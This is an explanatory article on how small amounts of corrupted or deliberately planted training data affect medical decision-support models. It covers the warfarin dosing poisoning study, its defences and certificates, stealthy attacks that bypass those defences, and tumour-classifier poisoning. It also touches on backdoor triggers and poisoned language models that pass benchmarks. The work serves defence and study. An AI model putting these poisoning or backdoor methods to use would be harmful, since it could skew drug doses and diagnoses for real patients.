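# Small amounts of corrupted training data in medical decision-support AI

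## How training data shape a clinical recommendation

A clinical decision-support model produces output that informs a diagnosis, test, dose or treatment for a patient. These models range from one-line formulas that a doctor can work out on paper to neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers. Older systems used rules that experts wrote by hand. Most newer ones learn from data. Developers collect records of past patients, images or medical text, and a fitting procedure adjusts the model until its output matches the data.

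A corrupted record is a training example whose label, measurements or text are wrong, whatever the cause. Hospitals produce such records every day, and most do no visible harm to the models trained on them. But it is hard to know when a handful of them can change the advice a particular patient gets.

### Four models and what they learned from

Warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, has one of the simplest kinds of model. Too little leaves a patient open to stroke, too much causes bleeding, and the right dose varies a good deal from person to person. Ujjin, Pongbangli and colleagues (2025), in *A simple formula for predicting the warfarin dose in atrial fibrillation*, took 520 Thai patients with an irregular heartbeat whose doctors had already found a dose that worked, and fitted a formula to them:

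daily dose (mg) = 3 + 0.02 × weight (kg) − 0.02 × age (years) − 0.4 × serum creatinine (mg/dL)

For a 70-year-old who weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) of 1.0, the predicted dose is 2.4 mg a day. The coefficients were fitted by linear regression, which minimizes the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual doses. Each coefficient depends on all 520 records.

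A risk score works in a similar way but predicts an event. PREVENT, the set of equations that the 2026 American cholesterol guideline recommends, estimates the ten-year probability of heart attack or stroke from age, blood pressure, cholesterol, kidney function and a few other facts. According to *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* (Murphy, Hershey and colleagues, 2026), its developers fitted it to data from about three million people and took the outcomes from insurance claims and electronic records. The guideline divides the probability into bands at 3, 5 and 10 percent. Murphy and colleagues treat 5 percent as the guideline's threshold for recommending a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug.

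Programs that read medical images learn from labeled examples instead of following an equation someone wrote. Transpara, a commercial program that reads mammograms, is a convolutional neural network, which picks out visual patterns through many layers of internal weights. During training, a program compares the network's output for each image with that image's label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, repeating this many times. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) report in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* that version 1.7 learned from more than 200,000 mammograms, over 10,000 of them showing biopsy-confirmed cancers. Transpara gives each examination a score from 1 to 10.

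The fourth kind is the language model. At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, a tool named AI Consult sends a clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and returns a green, yellow or red signal with a short comment. A language model gets most of its medical knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large general collection. Developers may then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Penda did no fine-tuning of its own. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a general model with a long prompt that contains a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of each colour. The study covered 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and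 13 percent fewer treatment errors. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a later randomised trial of 9,691 patients. The tool improved notes and treatment plans, but treatment failed in 2.2 percent of patients with the tool and 2.0 percent without it, with no significant difference after adjustment.

### How the data go wrong

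Errors can enter medical training data in several ways. A radiologist may miss a faint tumour, so the mammogram is archived as healthy. A clerk may pick the neighbouring code on an insurance form and record a stroke the patient never had. A nurse may enter a weight in pounds in a field for kilograms. On the web, people may copy a false claim about a drug from page to page until it appears hundreds of times. Someone may also plant false records or articles where a developer will collect them.

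Wrong labels are not rare in training data. Whang, Roh and colleagues (2021), in *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning*, cite a range of 8 to 38 percent wrong labels in several real-world datasets, not specifically medical ones. In medicine, experts can also disagree about which label is correct. Those who assign sleep stages to a night's recording agree with one another only 72 to 82 percent of the time, according to *LLM-Assisted Label Noise Correction for EEG-Based Sleep Stage Classification* (2026), so a sizeable part of any such dataset depends on who scored it. Accurate records can also mislead a model, which is a separate problem from corruption. Agweyu and colleagues point out that language models learn largely from the health systems of rich countries and may fit Kenyan patients poorly.

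Label noise consists of wrong labels that arise by accident, from missed diagnoses or coding errors. Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training data to change what a model does. In label flipping, the simplest form, an attacker switches some labels from one class to another. Noise and poisoning can produce identical records, but the same number of bad records can do more damage when they are planted deliberately. Accidental errors partly cancel out, since some doses are typed too high and others too low, whereas an attacker can choose records that all push the model the same way. Accidental errors can also be lopsided, though. Radiologists miss faint tumours far more often than obvious ones, so their errors are concentrated in patients with faint tumours.

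A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase in a note or a small mark in the corner of an X-ray. Poisoning is one way to create a backdoor; an attacker with access to the model can also alter its weights directly.

Two further problems look the same to a clinician, because the advice is wrong, but they do not change the trained model. One is an error in the input at the time of use. If someone enters the weight of the 60 kg patient above as 132, the figure in pounds, the correct formula gives 3.84 mg instead of 2.4 mg, an overdose of 60 percent. If they enter creatinine in the European unit, about 88 instead of 1.0, the formula gives a negative dose, which nobody would prescribe. Language models that look things up in hospital databases face input errors on a larger scale. *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), a test environment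 with 5,486 pairs of clean and deliberately disturbed tasks built on real hospital records, found that most models succeeded on all four attempts for fewer than half the tasks.

The other is retrieval, which means fetching documents when a question is asked. A false article that a search brings up can spoil an answer just as a false sentence in Penda's guideline summary could, without changing GPT-4o itself. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides threats to hospitals into those that act before a model enters use and those that act after. Correcting the weight or withdrawing the article can make the next answer right, but a model that learned from the false article keeps what it learned until somebody retrains or replaces it.

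### Shares and counts

Two measures describe how much of a dataset is corrupted. The contamination rate is the share of training examples (or tokens, the word fragments developers use to measure text) that are corrupted. The poison count is the number of corrupted examples. If a dataset has one corrupted record, its poison count is one whether it holds 100 records or a million, but the contamination rate falls from 1 percent to 0.0001 percent.

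The rate of corrupted data and the amount of it can lead to opposite conclusions about risk. If the damage depends on the rate, larger datasets are safer, because an attacker has to plant more text to reach the same rate. If it depends on the amount, a larger dataset gives little protection, and some experiments on language model pretraining suggest that this is the case. A tiny rate may also require a large effort from the attacker. For example, 0.001 percent of 100 billion tokens is a million tokens, about the length of several novels.

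### One wrong dose in a hundred

Suppose 100 patients take warfarin and a clinic wants a typical weekly dose from their records. Ninety-nine take 35 mg a week. The hundredth also takes 35, but someone typed 350. The mean of the records is

(99 × 35 + 350) / 100 = 38.15 mg

so a contamination rate of 1 percent has raised the estimate by 9 percent. The median, the middle value once the doses stand in order, is still 35.

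A record's influence is its effect on the estimate. In this example, the typo raises the mean by the size of the error divided by the number of patients, 315/100 or 3.15 mg. This effect has no upper limit, and a typo of 3,500 would have added 34.65 mg. The median is the same whether the bad value is 350 or 3,500, because either is just one value above the middle. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives a smaller example with five measurements of a length. When one of them, 6.31, is recorded as 63.1, the mean rises from 6.29 to 17.65 and the median stays at 6.28.

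The mean and the median respond differently to a false record because they minimise different quantities. The mean is the number with the smallest sum of squared distances to the data, and the median is the number with the smallest sum of unsquared distances. Squaring makes a gap of 315 mg count 99,225 times as much as a gap of 1 mg, so the mean moves slightly away from the 99 correct records to get closer to the false one. The warfarin formula has the same weakness because linear regression also minimises squared error. Classifiers usually train on a different loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label, but this loss also rises steeply for large errors. If a model gives a 99.9 percent chance of cancer to an image wrongly labelled "healthy", that image adds about 6.9 to the loss, compared with 0.001 if the label were correct.

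Statisticians measure an estimate's resistance to bad data by its breakdown point, the smallest share of records that someone would have to replace to move the estimate arbitrarily far. The breakdown point for the mean of 100 patients is one in 100, and it shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. For the median, it is about half. Our clinic's median stays at 35 with up to 49 false records, but 50 false records could move it to any value.

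A 20 percent shift in a dose is bad enough, and no clinic would act on an average of a million milligrams, so "arbitrarily far" is a strange standard here. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, instead use the smallest share of records whose replacement can shift an estimate by at least a chosen amount η. This share is m/n, where m is the smallest number of records that must be replaced and n is the total number. Ujjin and colleagues counted a predicted dose as appropriate if it fell within 20 percent of the true one, which gives η = 7 for a dose of 35 mg. If a false record can hold any value, a single record of 735 mg shifts our mean that far. If the only errors are tenfold slips to 350 mg, it takes three, which raise the mean to 44.45 mg. A form that rejects implausible entries therefore helps somewhat, even if it can't detect false entries that are plausible.

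A certificate is a proof that a particular prediction cannot change if at most a stated number of training records are corrupted. Robust training has a more modest aim: its methods are designed to limit the effect of corrupted examples. One old method lets a record's influence grow with its distance from the fit up to a set point, then holds it constant. Another drops the records that fit worst. Robust methods have drawbacks. Rousseeuw and Hubert note that the median is a less precise estimate than the mean on clean, bell-shaped data. A method that discards unusual records will also sometimes discard accurate records of unusual patients.

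In regression, a record's effect depends on where it lies as well as how wrong it is. Leverage is how strongly a record could pull on a fitted line because its inputs are unusual, much as a push at the end of a seesaw does more than a push near the pivot. Rousseeuw and Hubert show this with 47 stars plotted by temperature and brightness. Most of the stars lie along a rising band, but the least-squares line slopes downwards because four giant stars off to one side pull it towards them. Those four are correct observations of a different type of star, and they don't stand out as bad fits because the line now passes close to them. An unusual patient with a correct record makes the fit more accurate, so leverage isn't harmful in itself.

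The Thai warfarin patients allow a rough calculation. Their weights average 61.5 kg with a standard deviation of 14, and with weight as the only input the fitted dose rises by 0.028 mg a day for each extra kilogram. Imagine that someone typed one patient's 3 mg as 30. If this patient is of average weight, the slope stays where it was and every prediction goes up by 27/520, or 0.05 mg, which no one would notice. If the patient weighs 130 kg, the slope changes by

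27 × (130 − 61.5) / (519 × 14²) ≈ 0.018

and climbs from 0.028 to 0.046. The prediction for a person of average weight is still only 0.05 mg too high. For someone who weighs 100 kg it is about 0.75 mg too high, roughly a fifth of the dose. The contamination rate is 0.19 percent in both cases.

### The same average, a different patient

In that calculation, most patients get nearly the right dose but heavy patients don't, so the fault would hardly show in a test of average error. Averages generally hide errors confined to a small group of patients, as studies with uncorrupted data clearly show.

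*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. Of these, 200 preceded an interval cancer, which is a cancer found after a screening round in which radiologists had found nothing. The old version gave its highest score to 90 of the 200 and the new version to 89. Although the totals were nearly equal, the result changed for 47 women, of whom 24 lost the top score and 23 gained it, and only 66 received it from both versions. The cause was a software update that changed the design and added training data. The new version was better on all cancers taken together.

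The warfarin formula is a second case. Its dose was within 20 percent of the true dose for 39.2 percent of patients, while a flat 3 mg dose for everyone was that close for 38.7 percent. The formula had almost no advantage on that measure, but the flat dose was too high for 229 patients and the formula's dose was too high for 142.

Thresholds can turn a small difference in predicted risk into a different recommendation. Risks of 4.9 and 5.1 percent are practically the same forecast, but they fall on opposite sides of the threshold for a statin. Murphy and colleagues compared PREVENT with the equations it replaced in 6,098 adults, using the C-statistic, which is roughly the share of patient pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who had a heart attack or stroke first. PREVENT scored 0.727 and the older equations scored 0.730, but 29.4 percent of people moved to a different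 risk band, 506 lost a statin recommendation and 215 gained one. Part of that change came from the guideline's new thresholds. A cleaner comparison keeps the thresholds fixed and replaces the full PREVENT equation with the short version, which omits three inputs. The C-statistic falls from 0.727 to 0.722, and the share of people with a statin recommendation rises from 50.4 to 54.0 percent, a net increase of about 220 people.

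Average scores can also hide the effects of corrupted data. Goh and colleagues warn that language models trained on poisoned text score about as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks. Studies of intensive-care and cancer models show that label noise can change individual predictions while barely changing overall accuracy. A backdoor is the extreme case, because it does not affect the score at all if no test question contains the trigger.

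### Why a few records can be enough

Squared errors make formulas fragile. Three other causes of fragility affect nearly every model, and the first is the shortage of data on rare conditions. If a dataset of a million patients includes only ten with a particular disease, one wrong label among those ten corrupts 10 percent of the data on that disease, even if every other label is correct. Tests of a model also include few rare cases. Lehnen and colleagues screened 15,356 women and found 12 with triple-negative breast cancer, an aggressive type. The AI system Transpara detected eight of the 12. A different result for one woman would have changed the measured detection rate by about eight percentage points.

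Errors are also harder to detect in small groups. A common check flags any value more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, but a bad value inflates both the mean and the standard deviation. Rousseeuw and Hubert's example of 63.1, about ten times the true length, lies only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, so the check misses it. This effect, called masking, is unavoidable in small samples because no value among n can lie more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean. For 100 patients the limit is 9.9, and our typo of 350 reaches it and is flagged. For eight or fewer patients the limit is below 2.5, so the check cannot flag any value, however extreme. Measuring distance from the median instead, in units that outliers don't inflate, gives the 63.1 a score above 1,200.

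A model's flexibility also affects which patients a false record harms. The warfarin formula has only four numbers, so fitting one false record shifts its advice to many other people, if only slightly. A deep network has enough free weights to reproduce a wrong label exactly while leaving its other outputs nearly unchanged, which Whang and colleagues describe as overfitting to wrong labels. The harm then falls on the few patients who resemble the false record, and may be large.

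Some evidence suggests that a less flexible model is safer when labeling errors are scattered, but even a simple model can learn consistent errors because they form a pattern. *Architectural Robustness to Label Noise Using Variational Quantum Circuits* (2026) describes a classifier for medical images whose design leaves it little room to fit wrong labels. When the experimenters flipped 30 percent or more of the labels at random, it beat its rivals on all six datasets. They also tested a 20 percent error rate with errors more likely on ambiguous images, which is closer to how doctors err. In that test, the best competing method led on all four datasets tried, by 3.9 to 7.7 points.

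Consistent mistakes also end up in the test data. Developers usually set aside part of their data to measure accuracy, and that part comes from the same hospitals, coders and radiologists as the rest. If the radiologists missed tumours in 50 of 1,000 test images and labelled those images healthy, a model that has learned to overlook such tumours can score 100 percent, while a model that finds all of them can score at most 95 percent.

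A similar problem affects even careful trials. Lehnen and colleagues counted a woman as free of cancer if neither the two radiologists nor the software led to a diagnosis. Any tumour that all three missed is therefore absent from the count, and their combined sensitivity of 100 percent (115 of 115 cancers) follows from the definition. The Norwegian study had better outcome data because a cancer registry recorded what happened to the women in the two years after each screening. Sleep stages have no such registry, so the label is the stage the expert recorded that night.

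## A warfarin dosing model with planted patient records

*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) examined how much worse a dosing formula gets when someone chooses false records to do as much damage as possible. The researchers added such records to a public research dataset and compared the formula's output with and without them. No patient received a dose based on these models. This was the first systematic study of data poisoning in linear regression, and most later work on the subject starts from it. Earlier attacks had mainly targeted classifiers such as spam filters.

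### Why warfarin is a hard test

Doctors monitor warfarin with the INR, a ratio that measures how long a patient's blood takes to clot. Most patients need an INR between 2 and 3 to avoid both clots and bleeding, according to *Application of machine learning techniques for warfarin dosage prediction*. *Beyond Mean Absolute Error* reports that the dose needed to stay in this range varies about tenfold from person to person. Ordinary dosing gets only 55 to 65 percent of patients into the range, according to *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy*. Newer drugs have replaced warfarin for many conditions, but it remains the first choice after a heart valve replacement.

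Two genes account for much of the variation in dose. CYP2C9 encodes the main enzyme that breaks warfarin down, and VKORC1 encodes the enzyme that warfarin blocks. *Pharmacogenetic studies with oral anticoagulants* reports that these genes, together with clinical factors such as age and weight, explain roughly half of the differences in dose. The rest is unexplained, so even a formula fitted to clean records makes large errors. *Beyond Mean Absolute Error* puts the average error for linear regression at 10 to 11 mg a week. Doctors therefore repeat the INR test and adjust the dose. These tests would expose a badly wrong recommendation, though perhaps only after the patient had taken several doses.

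The data came from the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium, which pooled the records of more than 5,700 patients from 22 research groups in 11 countries. *Estimation of the warfarin dose with clinical and pharmacogenetic data* (2009) gives the consortium's own dosing formula, built on 4,043 of these patients. Jagielski and colleagues kept patients with an INR between 2 and 3 and used 1,400 records to match the size of another dataset in their study. Each record holds the patient's demographic details, the reason for taking warfarin, the variants of the two genes and any other drugs that interact with those genes. These 67 facts become 167 numeric columns once every category has its own column.

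A third of the records were used for training, a third for validation and a third for testing. That leaves about 467 genuine patients to fit 167 coefficients, fewer than three patients per coefficient. Many of the columns must describe uncommon variants or drugs, where a few records can have a lot of leverage.

The researchers trained four kinds of linear model. Ordinary least squares minimises only the squared error. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squares of the coefficients, LASSO adds a penalty on their absolute sizes, which sets many of them to zero, and elastic net combines the two penalties. All four are similar to what clinics use. *Warfarin dosing strategies evolution and its progress* describes the standard genetic dosing algorithms as linear regression equations.

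### Two nested problems

Fitting the model means choosing the coefficients θ that minimise a loss L, the mean squared error plus any penalty. The attacker's problem contains this one:

choose D_p to maximise W(D′, θ*)

where θ* is the θ that minimises L(D_tr ∪ D_p, θ)

Here D_tr is the set of genuine training records, D_p is the set of planted ones, and W is the fitted model's error on a separate set of clean records, D′. The second line is ordinary training, carried out correctly but on data that includes the planted records. The first line is a search for the planted records that make W as large as possible after that training.

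The problem is difficult because the two lines depend on each other. Changing one planted record changes the fitted coefficients, which changes how much harm every other planted record does.

In the study, W covered all patients, so the attack aimed to make the formula generally useless. If W covered only a few chosen patients, the attack would target them alone. Jagielski and colleagues noted this option but left it for later work.

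Their main attack assumed that the attacker knows the training data and the type of model. They also tried designing the planted records from a different sample of patients. On the warfarin data, these records did more damage than those in the main attack, with errors 9 percent higher for LASSO and 30 percent higher for ridge. Keeping the training set secret would therefore not have given much protection.

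### How far the doses moved

The experimenters planted 4, 8, 12, 16 or 20 percent of the training records. At 20 percent, the recommended weekly doses changed as follows.

| Share of patients | Smallest change, ridge | Smallest change, LASSO |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 32% | 37% |
| 75 percent | 88% | 93% |
| 50 percent | 151% | 139% |
| 25 percent | 274% | 224% |
| 10 percent | 460% | 359% |

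With LASSO, the dose changed by at least 139 percent for half of the patients. The median dose before the attack was 30 mg a week, and a 139 percent increase would raise it to about 72 mg. The study gives the size of each change but not its direction. However, a change of more than 100 percent must be an increase unless the formula returned a negative dose. At a contamination rate of 8 percent, the median change was still 75 percent.

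The mean squared error also rose, by a factor of up to 155.7 across the study's three datasets (the other two concern loans and house prices). The increase looks smaller on the warfarin data. In *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020) repeated the attack in their own set-up, with doses scaled from 0 to 1. They reported that LASSO's error rose from 0.036 on clean data to 0.11 at 20 percent contamination. Their own attack, designed to scatter the training data as widely as possible, raised it to 0.14.

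A contamination rate of 20 percent is high, and Jagielski and colleagues used it as their maximum because earlier studies rarely assumed that an attacker could control more. The number of planted records is still fairly small. By the study's definition of the rate, 20 percent means adding about 117 planted records to the 467 genuine ones, and 8 percent means adding about 41. These records did so much damage partly because the training set was small, and the study did not test whether 41 would matter among 50,000.

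Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, tested a lower rate of planted records, 2 percent, on the same warfarin data. They assumed the attacker knew nothing about the model and had only a smaller dataset of the same kind. Across seven models, the median of the average errors rose from 8.49 to 11.07 mg a week, and the number of patients whose predicted dose was within 20 percent of the correct dose fell by about 21 percent.

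They chose 2 percent because one dishonest contributor could plant about that much. The dataset had 59 contributors, who each supplied 1.7 percent of it on average. The average research group supplied 4.5 percent, slightly more than the lowest rate that Jagielski and colleagues tried. A single insider could therefore carry out an attack at 2 to 4 percent, but an attack at 20 percent would take several groups or access to the pooled file.

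### Fitting, trimming and fitting again

Jagielski and colleagues also proposed a defence, TRIM. It is a form of robust training that relies on a trimmed loss, meaning a loss that leaves out the records that fit worst. The user has to state how many records to keep, n out of a total of N. TRIM then works like this:

1. Pick n records at random and fit the model to them.
2. Use that model to predict the dose for all N records, and compute each record's residual, the gap between the predicted and the recorded dose.
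3. Keep the n records with the smallest residuals and refit the model to those.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling.

In a simple example with five weekly doses, 30, 33, 35, 37 and a false 350, the model is the mean of the n = 4 doses that TRIM keeps. If the random start leaves out 33, the mean of the other four is 113, which is far from every dose but farthest from 350. TRIM then drops 350, restores 33 and gets a mean of 33.75. It keeps the same four doses in the next round, so it stops.

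The loss never rises from one round to the next, and there are only finitely many ways to choose n records, so the procedure always ends. Wen and colleagues criticised it because in theory it could take an enormous number of rounds, but in the original experiments it needed a few dozen at most and took about 0.02 seconds on the warfarin data.

For both ridge and LASSO, on all three datasets, the error after TRIM was within 1 percent of the error of a model trained without planted records. Older robust methods did much worse. Huber regression, which caps a record's influence at a set point, had 3.28 times the error of the undefended ridge model on the house-price data. RANSAC, which fits models to random subsets and looks for one that fits most records, had 4.66 times the error of a model trained on clean data. Jagielski and colleagues attribute this to the planted records' resemblance to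 genuine ones, since both methods look for outliers.

Huber regression, however, performed well in the test by Müller and colleagues. With 2 percent planted records, its average error on the warfarin data rose from 8.40 to 8.46 mg, while that of ridge regression rose from 8.49 to 10.99 mg. The planted doses in that test were far from the true ones, and Huber regression gives less weight to such large errors. How a method performs against one attack is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform against another.

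TRIM also has a mathematical guarantee, which holds if it finds the best possible subset of records. Let α be the number of planted records divided by the number of genuine ones. TRIM's mean squared error on at least a share 1 − α of the genuine records is then at most 1/(1 − α) times the clean model's training loss. With 20 planted records per 100 genuine ones, the error on at least 80% of the genuine patients is at most 1.25 times that loss. The guarantee doesn't cover the remaining patients, and it doesn't strictly apply to what TRIM returns, because TRIM may settle on a subset that isn't the best.

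### Genuine patients who look like errors

Those 20 could easily be the unusual ones. If the false 350 in the example above were instead a correct dose of 70 mg for a patient who needs that much, the same random starting choice would give a mean of 43, and TRIM would discard the 70 because it is farthest from that mean. The final answer would again be 33.75, even though every record was correct.

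A regression on 167 columns can do better than a mean, because a high dose won't look like an outlier if the patient's genes and weight explain it. But about half of the variation in warfarin dose has no known explanation, and a rare gene variant may appear in too few records for the model to learn its effect, so some correct records have large residuals. If a hospital ran TRIM on 467 clean records, set to remove 20 percent as contaminated, it would discard the records of 93 real patients, starting with those whose doses the formula predicted least accurately, and the average error might hardly change.

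The problem with TRIM is that the user must specify how many records are bad, which nobody knows in practice. The original experiments used the true number. Müller and colleagues planted 4 percent bad records in three datasets, including the warfarin one, and ran TRIM with guesses from 0 to 10 percent. Guesses that were too low left planted records in, guesses that were too high removed genuine ones, and both increased the error on new patients.

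The proposed defense, iTrim, runs TRIM with increasing guesses at the number of planted records and compares the training errors. The error falls steeply while each higher guess removes more planted records, then nearly levels off once they are gone. iTrim uses the guess at which the error levels off. With 2 percent planted records in the warfarin data, iTrim brought the median error back to 8.51 mg, compared with 8.49 mg on clean data, and the median loss of acceptable doses back to zero. One of the seven models, a support vector regressor, still gave 2.9 percent fewer patients an acceptable dose. The leveling-off point is easy to see only because the planted records fit so badly, so planted records that fit better should make it harder to find.

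Wen and colleagues proposed a different defence, Proda, which draws many small random groups of records, fits a line to each, and relies on at least one group containing no planted record. At 20 percent contamination, 22 groups of four records make this nearly certain, but with 50 records per group it takes about 807,000 groups. Each group needs more records than the model has inputs, and Wen and colleagues tested Proda on only three of the 204 columns in their version of the warfarin data. By the same calculation, using all 204 would require more than 10²⁰ groups.

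Proda also requires the user to assume a contamination rate. With 20 percent of the warfarin records planted, its error was 0.003 when the assumed rate was 20 percent and 0.104 when it was 10 percent. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend guessing high. But 0.003 is less than a tenth of the error on clean data, probably because Proda's score covers only the records it kept. If so, the score can't show whether guessing high harms the patients whose records were left out.

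### Attacks that avoid notice

TRIM relies on planted records having larger residuals than genuine ones. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who wants the planted records to be hard to detect as well as damaging. Each record then does less harm, so the attacker needs more of them. The paper tests TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER, a method that looks for records with an unusual influence on the fit. Its four datasets include one on heart disease but not the warfarin data.

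When the attack prioritised stealth, most of the defences produced a larger error than no defence, because they removed genuine records and kept planted ones. In a small artificial example, TRIM began to miss planted records at a contamination rate of about 24 percent, even though it was given their exact number. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suspect that by then the planted records have pulled the fitted line so close to them that the genuine records fit it worse than the planted ones do.

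The paper's own defence, BayesClean, fits a version of linear regression that also estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and rejects records that fall outside the resulting band. Planted records that disagree with the genuine ones widen the band, so the method rejects records less readily. It doesn't require an estimate of the contamination rate. BayesClean did better than most rivals when more than 20 to 30 percent of the records were bad, and about as well at lower rates with cruder attacks. The lower rates matter more for a hospital worried about one dishonest contributor. Another method, DUTI, also did well on three of the four datasets, but it needs a small set of already verified records.

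Other researchers have extended the nested formulation. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (2025) applies it to categorical inputs, like the gene variants in the warfarin data, and *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) applies it to logistic regression, which predicts the probability of an event instead of a quantity such as a dose.

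### Certificates for a single dose

Every defence so far has been tested against particular attacks, and a better attack may defeat it. A certificate avoids this problem by covering all possible errors of a stated kind. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022), in *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression*, found an exact certificate for least-squares regression when only the labels contain errors. In a dosing formula, the labels are the recorded doses.

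It works because a least-squares prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels:

prediction = z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + zₙyₙ

The weights z depend on the inputs of the training patients and the new patient, but not on any recorded dose. If at most k recorded doses are wrong, each by at most δ, the prediction can move by no more than δ times the sum of the k largest absolute weights. If this bound is less than the error the doctor can tolerate, the prediction is certified.

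In the data on 520 Thai patients, the number of errors a dose can be certified against differs greatly between two new patients. This example uses body weight as the only input, allows errors of up to 27 mg in a recorded daily dose, and tolerates a change of 0.6 mg in the predicted dose, which is a fifth of a 3 mg dose. For a new patient of average weight, each training record contributes 1/520 of the prediction, so each error moves it by at most 0.052 mg. The dose is certified against any 11 such errors, but 12 could change it by more than 0.6 mg. For a new patient of 100 kg, a single 27 mg error in the record of a 130 kg patient moves the prediction by 0.75 mg, so the dose can't be certified against even one error.

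Meyer and colleagues ran their method on American income data, certifying a predicted salary if the possible errors in the training data could not change it by more than $2,000. When up to 1 percent of the training salaries could be wrong by $2,000 each, they certified every prediction, and at 10 percent they certified 35.2 percent. With errors of up to $10,000, they certified 69.6 percent of predictions at a rate of 1 percent and none at 3 percent. At a given rate, the share certified depends only on the ratio of the possible error to the tolerated change.

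The certificate holds only if the inputs are correct and nobody has added records, so it doesn't cover the attack by Jagielski and colleagues, which adds whole patient records. It also relies on the exact least-squares formula, and LASSO has no such formula. Meyer and colleagues used no medical data, but they did compare racial groups. In Wisconsin, where 2.6 percent of the income records belonged to Black residents and 92.7 percent to white residents, they could certify a much smaller share of predictions for Black residents than for white residents. The gap was minimal in Georgia, Louisiana and Maryland, where the records were more evenly divided.

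## Tumour classifiers: how many wrong records change one result

A classifier that labels tumours benign or malignant has only two answers, so corrupted records either reverse a patient's result or leave it unchanged, whereas a recommended dose can be slightly wrong. *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues, 2015), one of the earliest studies of poisoned medical data, tested a general attack against six learning algorithms on five healthcare datasets. The attack generated false records and added them to the training set, either to push a model towards one chosen class or to make it wrong more often. An attacker could use it knowing only summary statistics of the training data and, in some cases, without any access to the data, though it then did less damage.

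The defence in that study is to track several measures of accuracy and look for unusual shifts. A hospital that retrains its model every month could catch a sudden fall in accuracy this way, but would probably miss a change that affects one patient in a thousand.

*Adversarial Attacks to Machine Learning-Based Smart Healthcare Systems* (2020) reports results for a related task, classifying the state of a monitored patient. The experimenters altered 10, 20 or 30 percent of the training data. With 30 percent altered, accuracy fell by 28.21 percent for logistic regression but by 2.15 percent for a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. With 10 percent altered, the largest fall was 10.28 percent, for a neural network. These contamination rates are high, and average accuracy doesn't show whether one patient's diagnosis depends on a handful of wrong records.

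### The smallest change that reverses a result

For each patient, the relevant number is the smallest number of training records that would have to change to reverse the prediction. If it is three, some set of three changes would reverse the prediction, but no smaller set would. This is close to Ke and Avella Medina's threshold breakdown point, which concerns a shifted estimate rather than a reversed diagnosis. The number varies between patients and depends on whether the changes add records, delete them or alter their labels.

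*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) uses a small example with 13 white and black points, which could equally be benign and malignant tumours. Each tumour has one measurement between 0 and 14. A decision tree sorts patients by yes-or-no questions about their measurements, and this one is limited to a single question. The best question is whether the measurement is 10 or less. Nine tumours are in that range, seven benign and two malignant, and the four above it are all malignant. A new patient with a measurement of 5 falls in the mostly benign group, so the tree predicts "benign".

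Suppose the question stays the same when the data change. Deleting five of the seven benign records leaves two benign and two malignant, which is a tie. Altering labels takes fewer changes, because each altered label moves a record from the benign count to the malignant count. Altering three labels leaves four benign and five malignant, which changes the prediction from benign to malignant.

In reality the question may change too. A tree picks the question that best separates the classes, and a few records can change that choice, which then affects every question further down. To be certain of the effect, one could retrain the tree on every possible version of the data. This takes 92 trees with up to two deletions among 13 records, and about 10²³ with up to ten among 1,000.

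### Training on every possible dataset at once

Drews and colleagues wrote a program, Antidote, that can prove a prediction stable without training all those trees. It assumes that an attacker has added up to n records to the training set and that nobody knows which ones. The clean dataset must then be the existing one minus at most n records. Antidote covers all the candidates as follows:

1. Describe every possible dataset at once by the full list of records and the number n that may have to go.
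2. For each question the tree could ask, compute the best and worst score it could get on any of these datasets. Keep every question that might come out on top.
3. For each of those questions, keep only the records on the same side as the patient.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the tree reaches its maximum depth.
5. Compute the lowest and highest possible share of each class among the remaining records. If the lowest share for one class is above the highest share for the other, the prediction is proven.

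Antidote can do this quickly because the scores depend only on how many records of each class fall on each side of a question, and because it follows only the patient's own path through the tree. In the example with 13 tumours, the question about 10 remains a best choice whichever two records are deleted. The benign share in the patient's group is 7/9, or 0.78. It falls to 5/7, or 0.71, if both deleted records are benign, and rises to 1 if both are malignant. The result is "benign" in every case, so Antidote certifies it against two planted records.

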